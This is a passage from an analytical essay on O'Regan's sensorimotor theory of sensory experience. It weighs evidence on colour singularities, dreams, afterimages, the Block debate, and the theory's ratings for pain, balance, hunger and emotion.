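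To measure this flattening, Philipona and O'Regan calculated each matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks signals along certain directions. An eigenvalue near zero means variation in that direction almost disappears. They sorted the three eigenvalues by size, divided the largest by the middle and the middle by the smallest, and took the larger ratio as their singularity index. For example, eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01 give ratios of 1.2 and 50, so the index is 50.

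They calculated the index for 320 chips from the Munsell system, a standard set of colour samples, using the most saturated chip at each hue and lightness. They then compared the results with the World Color Survey, in which people from 110 non-industrialised societies picked the best examples of their basic colour words. The most singular chips were close to the most popular examples of red, yellow, green and blue, and also to the "unique hues", such as a red that is neither yellowish nor bluish.

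Philipona and O'Regan suggested that such colours are easier to recognise because their signals vary in fewer ways when the light changes. They judged by eye how well the index matched the survey. Johnson and Wright, in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, criticised the lack of quantitative analysis, called the index mathematically and empirically faulty, and questioned the empirical significance of the mathematics. Witzel and colleagues later found that the index correlates with people's choices at r = 0.64, so it accounts for 41% of the variation in how often people chose each chip.

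The matrix has no term for movement, so it is unclear why this law should count as sensorimotor. A motionless viewer could learn the same rule by watching clouds pass over a field. Witzel and colleagues point out that natural light mostly changes slowly by itself, and that fast changes happen when the observer moves or tilts a surface. That makes movement a good way to discover the law without making it part of the law.

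### Does the match hold up?

Witzel and colleagues also varied the lights, sensors and surfaces in the calculation to find out which ones affected the match. The correlations with people's choices were as follows:

| Change to the calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None (daylight, human cones, most saturated chips) | 0.64 |
| Fluorescent lights | 0.64 |
| Randomly generated lights | 0.57 |
| Lights from the short-wavelength end of the spectrum only | −0.01 |
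| Chips with more even, lower saturation | 0.15 |
| Artificial surfaces that match those duller chips in white light | −0.10 |

The type of light hardly mattered as long as the lights covered the visible spectrum. More surprisingly, the match also mostly held when the researchers replaced human cones with invented sensors that covered the spectrum, including some that switched on and off at set wavelengths.

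The result depended heavily on the surfaces used, as the index explained only 2% of the variation in people's choices with the duller chips. The original chips differed in saturation, and the index correlated more strongly with saturation (r = 0.70) than with the choices. Perhaps people simply prefer vivid chips, which happen to be singular.

Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because a correlation of 0.54 remained after the researchers controlled for it statistically. People also rarely choose dull colours as best examples, so the survey may be the wrong comparison for dull chips. But unique hues depend only on hue, and the index's peaks didn't match those either. In the theory's favour, Philipona and O'Regan had found peaks near the unique hues when they compared surfaces of equal purity, a physical measure of distance from white.

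The artificial surfaces are a more direct problem for the claim that red is a law. Two surfaces can look the same red in white light although one is highly singular and the other is not. They may look somewhat different in other lights, as the theory predicts. But Witzel and colleagues note that surfaces that match in daylight would still look red under a tungsten bulb, so it isn't clear what law they share. They conclude that something particular about the Munsell chips, perhaps the purity of their pigments, produces the strong match. They cite early evidence that natural surfaces have similar peaks, but leave the question open. To his credit, O'Regan co-wrote this paper three years after he told Block that his approach to red was "surprisingly successful".

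If singular colours help people cope with changing light, they should also affect colour constancy, the ability to see a surface's colour as stable under different lights. Weiss, Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2017), in *Determinants of Colour Constancy and the Blue Bias*, considered singularities among several possible influences on constancy and tested people under simulated lights of 40 hues. Constancy was best under bluish daylight. Two other factors, a bias towards blue and how far people agreed on the name of the light's colour, explained over 68% of the variation in the colours people set to look grey.

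Even a perfect match would not explain everything O'Regan promised to explain. A high index makes red, green and blue all special, so it can't explain why red looks red and not green. To explain that, O'Regan would have to appeal to the matrices themselves, which do differ.

### Why words fail

O'Regan gives two explanations for why sensory qualities cannot be described. For one of them, he and his colleagues compare seeing red to tying shoelaces. Most adults know they can tie their shoelaces but would struggle to describe how. If seeing red is also a practical skill, we should expect it to be hard to describe too.

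The other explanation is that cognitive access is limited. As O'Regan told Block, very many laws describe any interaction with a red surface. The brain registers some of them and recognises a familiar category. The person has access to the category "red" and to facts such as that the experience is visual and happening now, but not to the laws themselves. Some laws are also specific to her. O'Regan and colleagues point out that the link between commands to the eye muscles and the resulting signals in the optic nerve depends on each person's wiring. She therefore cannot describe or share part of what seeing is like for her.

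Both explanations account for why people can't describe these qualities. But people also feel that there is something left to describe, and the shoelace example doesn't explain this feeling. A woman who can't describe how she ties her shoelaces doesn't think the knot has a quality beyond words. She can show someone how to tie it, and a diagram would work nearly as well.

Limited access better explains why a person finds sensory qualities impossible to describe. She can tell two shades apart without having a name for either, so she has good evidence that she is responding to more than she can say. On O'Regan's account, she is responding to laws that she can't state. But scientists can state them, and if the nine numbers in a matrix captured the law of red, she probably wouldn't feel that reading them had put her experience into words. The philosopher Frank Jackson made a similar point in 1982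 with Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never left a black-and-white room. Mary still seems to learn something when she first sees red.

O'Regan can answer that knowing about a law differs from having a brain tuned to it. He told Block that a Martian could think about the human laws of red, but its brain could not be tuned to them because it has different sense organs and muscles. The shoelace comparison applies again, since reading about a knot doesn't train the fingers. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow defended a similar reply to Jackson, that Mary gains an ability rather than a new fact.

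However, ineffability does not favour O'Regan's theory over its rivals. O'Regan and colleagues claim that ineffability would be hard to explain if the brain generated sensations. But a neuroscientist who believes the brain does generate them can say that people have access to the results of colour processing and not to its workings. O'Regan gives the same explanation, but in terms of laws instead of neurons.

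### Could two people's reds be swapped?

Since John Locke, philosophers have asked whether one person might see red where another sees green, although both call tomatoes red. O'Regan argues that an equivalent swap is inconceivable for softness, because the sponge's yielding is part of what feeling softness means. He makes this argument only for softness, but his theory implies that two people who interact with red things under exactly the same laws must experience red the same way, because nothing else about the experience could differ.

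The colour model shows how this might work. Suppose that someone's long- and medium-wavelength cones had swapped their connections to the brain before birth. In the model, the swap changes only the order of the three numbers. The eigenvalues of every surface's matrix stay the same, so a brain learning the laws from scratch would find the same structure. If colour depended instead on which neurons were active, she might see red where others see green. The model also implies that vivid yellow and blue could not be switched unnoticed, because yellow surfaces flatten the signal towards a plane and blue ones towards a line.

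O'Regan allows smaller differences between people. If individual wiring contributes to what seeing is like, two people may experience red slightly differently. A scientist could in principle measure how the laws governing their vision differ, though no test could detect the complete swap of color experiences that philosophers imagine. But if wiring contributes to the quality of red, O'Regan needs to explain why exchanging the cones' connections would leave that quality unchanged.

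O'Regan also has to explain why people find swapped reds so easy to imagine. He could say that people learn the word "red", unlike "soft", without learning any law, so they don't notice that the swap makes no sense. Block instead concludes from this contrast that the link between softness and squeezing follows trivially from the meaning of "soft", and that his own brain-based view can accept it too. If so, the sponge example does not support the claim about red. That claim needs a law that is present whenever people experience red, and Block insisted that this includes when they only imagine it or dream of it.

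## Dreams, pain, hunger and balance as tests of the account

When a woman dreams of a red door, no light from a door reaches her eyes, and turning her head in the dream changes nothing on her retina. Yet the door can seem as real as any she has seen awake. This is awkward for a theory that explains presence by how movement changes sensory input.

O'Regan and colleagues answered this in 2005 by extending their Porsche example. Suppose that while the driver has her eyes closed and is not touching the controls, someone removes the whole car except her seat. They say she would still have the feel of driving, because she still expects the car to respond. A dreamer makes the same mistake for longer. He implicitly assumes that moving his eyes would reveal more detail and that a sudden event would catch his attention. Because he is asleep, he pays no attention to signs that these assumptions are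 false, and he accepts bizarre events at face value.

O'Regan and colleagues also think dreams favour their account over theories in which the brain builds a detailed picture. On their account, the dreaming brain only has to be in the state it is in when more detail is available, which should be much easier to produce than a whole scene. They explain mental images in the same way, and say that images are fleeting because nothing in the world fulfils the expectations behind them.

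### Finding out that one is dreaming

According to O'Regan and colleagues, bodiliness is what ultimately lets people realise they are dreaming. The classic test is to try switching on a light and see whether the usual change follows.

This test is less reliable than they suggest. In *Switching On a Light While Lucid*, Tart recalls Keith Hearne's observation that lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming, could not switch on a light. Some months after hearing this, Tart had an ordinary dream in which he flipped a wall switch and a large number of fluorescent lights came on. This is only one anecdote, but it shows that actions can have their usual effects in a dream. People also realise they are dreaming from oddities that have nothing to do with the effects of their movements. One man described in *Juggling the Limits of Lucidity* often did so when he noticed unusually large crowds.

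Eye movements provide a better test of O'Regan's view. Awake people can follow a slowly moving object smoothly with their eyes, but when they only imagine one, their eyes move in jumps. In *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming*, LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo (2018) asked seven frequent lucid dreamers to move a thumb slowly in a dream, in a circle or along a line, and to follow it with their eyes. The dreamers marked the start and end of the task by looking left and right twice, and electrodes near their eyes recorded these signals. Six completed the task.

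Their eyes followed the dreamed thumb about as smoothly as they followed a real one. In the circle task, the share of time their eyes moved smoothly was about 22 percentage points higher in dreams than when they imagined the thumb while awake with closed eyes. One participant also imagined the movement during a dream, and her eyes moved in jumps more often than when she watched the dreamed thumb.

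The sample was tiny, but the result supports O'Regan's distinction between dreams, which resemble seeing, and weak mental images, which he thinks are more like thinking. It does not show that the laws of vision hold in dreams, because a sensorimotor law describes how movement changes the input. Here the dreamed image guided the movement, and the retina supplied no input. LaBerge and colleagues suggest that the brain's motion areas are active enough during such dreams to drive the eyes. That explanation would fit Ned Block's view that the basis of experience is in the brain.

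### Afterimages and the question of which laws

Block began his 2012 debate with O'Regan by asking which laws are supposed to determine the quality of an experience. He used afterimages as well as the experiment on grasping blocks at the edge of vision. If someone stares at a red rectangle for a minute or two and then looks at white paper, she sees a green rectangle. It looks bigger when she moves the paper away and smaller when she brings it closer. This is Emmert's law, and most people find it surprising because real objects do roughly the opposite. Block concluded that two experiences can be alike even though they obey different laws.

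O'Regan replied that the laws explain both the likeness and the differences. A red afterimage excites the cones much as a red surface would. When the eyes move, the input changes as it would if they were following a moving red surface, so the afterimage looks red and seems to travel with the gaze. But it also changes size oddly, fades, and doesn't respond normally to blinks or changes of lighting, and it looks strange in exactly these respects.

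This is a good answer for afterimages, but it relies heavily on what is happening in the retina, as O'Regan said himself. He added that a brief flash gives a convincing visual experience because the input resembles what the eye receives from moment to moment. Dreams and deliberate mental images need no input from the eyes, so he cannot explain them this way.

Block also pointed out that O'Regan's laws are supposed to determine the quality of an experience whether or not the person is conscious of it. Yet conscious and unconscious perception can have opposite effects. When experimenters ask people not to give a response that a stimulus suggests, they avoid it more often than chance if they saw the stimulus consciously, and less often than chance if they did not. O'Regan answered that this difference comes from the kind of cognitive access people have, which he treats separately from quality.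 But he had also said that every law that affects behaviour belongs to the quality. He therefore needs a way to tell which differences in behaviour come from access and which from the laws, and he did not offer one.

### What perceived, imagined and dreamed red have in common

Block then challenged O'Regan to name a single sensorimotor law that is common to seeing red, imagining red and dreaming of red, but not to the same experiences of green. He repeated the challenge several times.

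O'Regan said that in dreams and strong imagery the brain is in a state much like its state in normal seeing. Block replied that this was his own theory. He accused O'Regan of offering a law for normal seeing but a brain state for dreams and imagery, as if someone defined water as whatever comes out of taps or else has the chemistry of what comes out of taps. The chemistry alone would then determine what counts as water. O'Regan rejected the comparison because water is a substance and, in his view, experience is not. Experiences of red need not share a material, just as living things need not. He said they share the law to which the brain is "tuned", whether or not that law actually holds at the time.

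Block called tuning a metaphor, so O'Regan explained it with the example of squeezing a sponge. While someone squeezes the sponge, her brain detects that the current relation between action and input is one it has encountered before. She has cognitive access to the result, so she knows she is feeling something soft. Either step can go wrong. Brain stimulation or a hallucination might put the brain in the state it is in when it detects softness. In a dream, a person might have mistaken access to what her brain has detected.

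Tuning can partly explain how dreams fit O'Regan's account. Someone climbing a dark staircase may lift her foot for a step that isn't there. Her body's state counts as readiness for a step because of how real steps have behaved in the past. Similarly, a dreaming brain could be tuned to the law of red while nothing red is present. Seeing and dreaming would then share a law, although the law would hold only during seeing.

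O'Regan never said which law the brain is tuned to when someone dreams of red. The laws he proposes for red concern how light from a surface changes as the surface or the eyes move. Block asked readers to picture a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees anticlockwise and put it on top of a J. They see an umbrella, but most would struggle to say where the light in their image comes from or what would happen if they moved their heads. O'Regan could class this as weak imagery, which has no sensory presence. For vivid dreams, though, his only evidence that the brain is tuned to red and not green seems to be that the dreamer reports red.

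Block's final example was a brain in a vat that happens to have exactly the same activity as the brain of someone seeing red. O'Regan agreed that it would experience red, provided the illusion was perfect and the brain had encoded a complete past that included seeing red things. A brain that formed by chance could meet this condition without ever having had a body. So O'Regan's earlier requirement that a perceiver must once have moved becomes a requirement that its brain be in the state it would be in if the perceiver had moved.

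This is a large concession, because if a brain in a vat can feel softness, then feeling softness can't always consist in pressing something and having it yield. O'Regan said that the interaction "usually" constitutes the experience and that the vat is a pathological case. But the appeal of his theory was that nobody could ask why the interaction comes with a feel, because the two were the same thing. In the vat there is no interaction, so one can ask why being tuned to a law should feel like anything. Block won the argument about whether the brain state is enough for the experience to occur, but O'Regan still disagrees with him about why a brain state is an experience of red and not green. O'Regan explains this by the law to which the brain is tuned.

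### Pain and balance on the 2005 plot

Balance, limb position and pain raise a different problem, because the body provides signals about them but they are hard to group with sights and sounds. On the phenomenality plot, O'Regan and colleagues gave limb position high bodiliness, since moving a limb always changes the signals from its muscles and joints, and no grabbiness, since a change of posture doesn't divert attention. They rated balance the same way. When the head tilts, the body corrects its posture automatically, without interrupting thought. As the plot predicts, people know where their limbs are and that they are upright, but they don't usually experience either the way they experience a sound.

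O'Regan and colleagues described pain as having especially high grabbiness, because it is almost impossible to ignore, but less bodiliness than sight. A person can pull her finger out of a fire or rub an aching leg, but pressing on her head does little for a headache. They suggested that this lower bodiliness might explain why headaches seem to be inside us and are often hard to locate.

This suggestion is reasonable, but it changes the role of bodiliness. On the plot, less bodiliness is supposed to make a state seem less sensory, yet a bad headache seems no less *felt* than a sound, only more internal. How strongly an experience takes hold of someone can therefore vary separately from where it seems to come from, and a single scale from thought to sensation cannot show both.

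The same difficulty came up in the Convergent Science Network interview, when Verschure mentioned the very strong feel of running short of oxygen. O'Regan replied that suffocation and tiredness "don't seem quite so present" as the five classic senses, though he accepted that there might be a continuum. But few people who have been unable to breathe would say it felt less present than the sound of a bell.

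### Locus and imposingness

In *How voluntary control over information and body movements determines "what it's like"*, O'Regan distinguishes two aspects of an experience. Its locus is where it seems to come from (the world, the body or the mind), and its imposingness is how strongly it takes hold of us. He suggests that when people say there is "something it's like" to have an experience, they are largely talking about these two aspects.

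O'Regan explains locus, or where an experience seems to be, by bodiliness, insubordinateness and a new property, interruptibility. Input is interruptible if something can cut it off, as when a passing lorry blocks the view of a shop or a closed door muffles a voice. An experience with all three properties seems to come from the outside world. Sound through headphones seems to be inside the head because turning the head no longer changes the timing or loudness at each ear. Afterimages largely lack all three properties, and O'Regan says that "after a moment of consideration" we attribute them to our internal world. This describes how we judge the afterimage more than how it looks, since the green rectangle still appears to be on the paper.

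He explains imposingness by the ways an experience makes us lose control of our movements, attention or motivation. Pain does all three, since it makes people flinch, interrupts their thinking and makes them want it to stop.

O'Regan also splits grabbiness into two kinds of effect. An alerting mechanism interrupts a person, as when a loud bang makes her freeze and lose her train of thought. An orienting mechanism draws her eyes to a slight movement at the edge of her vision and so helps her see what it is. In his earlier papers, he used "grabbiness" for both.

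O'Regan had long argued that a visual scene seems spread out before us all at once because any sudden change in it would draw our gaze. He now uses this orienting response to compare vision with the other senses. Hearing has a similar mechanism, but heads turn more slowly than eyes and ears locate things less precisely. An orchestra therefore tends to merge into one texture of sound, and picking out an instrument takes effort. A tap on the back alerts us, but moving doesn't help us feel it better. To feel our socks, we have to turn our attention to our feet.

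The socks example is useful because skin, like the retina, receives input from many places at once, yet people have no continuous impression of their whole skin. Simultaneous input is therefore not enough to make a sense seem spread out. It is harder to tell whether orienting explains the difference between seeing and hearing because, as O'Regan notes, the eyes also pick up much finer spatial detail than the ears.

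The table gives O'Regan's ratings for six experiences. More plus signs mean more of the property, and a minus sign means little or none. He rates emotions as one group and mental experiences as another, so the rows for anger and loneliness show the ratings for their groups.

| Experience | Insubordinateness | Bodiliness | Interruptibility | Where it seems to be | Loss of control of movement | Loss of control of attention | Loss of control of motivation |
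|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | +++ | +++ | +++ | In the world | +++ | +++ | − |
| Smell | + | + | + | Near the nose | − | ++ | + |
| Balance | + | +++ | − | Inside the body | +++ | + | − |
| Hunger | − | − | − | Inside the body | ++ | ++ | + |
| Anger | − | − | − | Inside the body | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Loneliness | − | − | − | In the mind | − | − | − |

Some of these ratings differ from those of 2005, when O'Regan and colleagues grouped smell with vision, hearing and touch as a prototypical sense, though they admitted that its bodiliness was "less clear". O'Regan now says that a smell changes only slowly when we sniff or move, and fluctuates little by itself, so it seems to be near the nose rather than out in the world. He now gives balance a little power over attention, because a sudden lurch can be impossible to ignore. He also gives strong imposingness to urges such as the need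 to breathe, which he had played down in the interview.

The revision handles pain much better than the plot did, because a headache can be internal and still hold someone's full attention. But it has trouble distinguishing bodily states from mental ones. Hunger, anger and loneliness have identical ratings on the three properties that are supposed to determine where a feeling is located, yet hunger and anger seem to be in the body and loneliness in the mind. O'Regan writes that mental states are even less open to outside influence than bodily ones, but his ratings don't reflect this. The difference seems to come from the other half of the theory, since hunger and anger affect the body and loneliness, on his account, does not.

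Loneliness is also a problem for imposingness. O'Regan says that a person experiences loneliness only when she stands back and reflects on it, and that she can voluntarily control the memories and ideas involved. Many lonely people would say that they have such thoughts involuntarily. But if O'Regan is right, loneliness feels like something without any loss of control, so imposingness can't be necessary for an experience to feel like something.

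He also takes ordinary language as a sign that hunger and pain are more like states than perceptions, since people say "I am hungry" and "I have a pain", not "I perceive my hunger" or "I sense the pain". But in the earlier interview he had used everyday speech to group pain with seeing red, saying that "one feels the pain and one sees the redness", whereas people don't feel their posture in the same way. Such phrases are weak evidence if they can support either grouping.

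O'Regan calls the ratings a first sketch, open to debate and correction. He based them on argument and says psychophysical experiments should test them. He also suggests looking at the brain's wiring. If he is right, the five classic senses should have some direct way to interrupt the areas that handle thinking, and the signals for balance and limb position should lack one.

### Is hunger only a matter of noticing?

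O'Regan argues that a lack of food directly changes what a person wants and is ready to do, and that "hunger" is our name for being mentally engaged in noticing those changes. Most people would instead say that a lack of food makes them feel hungry and that this feeling makes them want to eat. O'Regan treats stomach cramps and weakness as separate sensations, and suggests that what remains may be mainly a motivation to eat.

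O'Regan recognises that this seems to leave out "really feeling" the hunger. He answers that the missing part is locus and imposingness. The hungry person implicitly notes that what is happening to her is in her body and is partly taking over her thoughts.

Imposingness helps O'Regan answer one kind of counterexample. A patient whose doctor tells her that her blood sugar is low may decide that she wants to eat, even though she isn't hungry. O'Regan can say that she chose her motivation, whereas hunger would have forced it on her. A harder case is someone who has just had a large meal and can't stop thinking about the chocolate in the cupboard. His desire to eat is involuntary and keeps interrupting his work, yet he would say that he isn't hungry. O'Regan could reply that the man's body isn't short of food. But the man can tell a craving from hunger without knowing anything about his metabolism,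 partly because his stomach doesn't feel empty.

That suggests O'Regan may be nearly right about what remains of hunger once he sets aside the cramps and weakness. It also means that much of the feel of hunger lies in those sensations, and explaining why they feel like anything is as hard as it is for pain.

O'Regan insists that bodily experiences do not *produce* a loss of control, yet he also writes that "they cause us to lose control" and that this is part of what they are like. If "they" are the experiences, he has brought back experience as a step between the bodily state and the loss of control. To be consistent, he must mean that the underlying states of the body cause the loss of control, and that the experience consists in our noticing it.

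O'Regan's account of anger combines two kinds of noticing. An angry person reviews what someone has done to her and notes her own hostile wishes, and she also implicitly knows that her jaw is set and her muscles are tense. Seth explains emotions and moods by the brain's predictions about how actions will affect the body's vital variables, such as temperature and blood sugar. *"Being You. A New Science of Consciousness" by Anil Seth*, a review of his book, expresses doubt that all emotions and moods can be reduced to such predictions. O'Regan's account has an advantage here because it includes the person's thoughts about the offence as well as her bodily state. However, a person can snap at a colleague and only later realise that she was angry. O'Regan would have to say either that she wasn't yet experiencing anger or that she was noticing it without knowing that she was doing so.

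No detailed reply to the 2023 paper seems to have appeared by late 2026, but some recent work on bodily feelings conflicts with it. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* argues that feelings of the body's internal state are spontaneously conscious and form a continuous stream on which the sense of self rests. On O'Regan's account, by contrast, there must already be a self to probe the body's states before anyone can experience hunger. The disagreement matters most for newborn babies. O'Regan describes a baby's hunger as a lack of food that makes it show its need and eat, and says that the probing comes later, after the brain has learned how eating relieves the need. On the opposing view, a baby could feel hungry before it had learned any of this.
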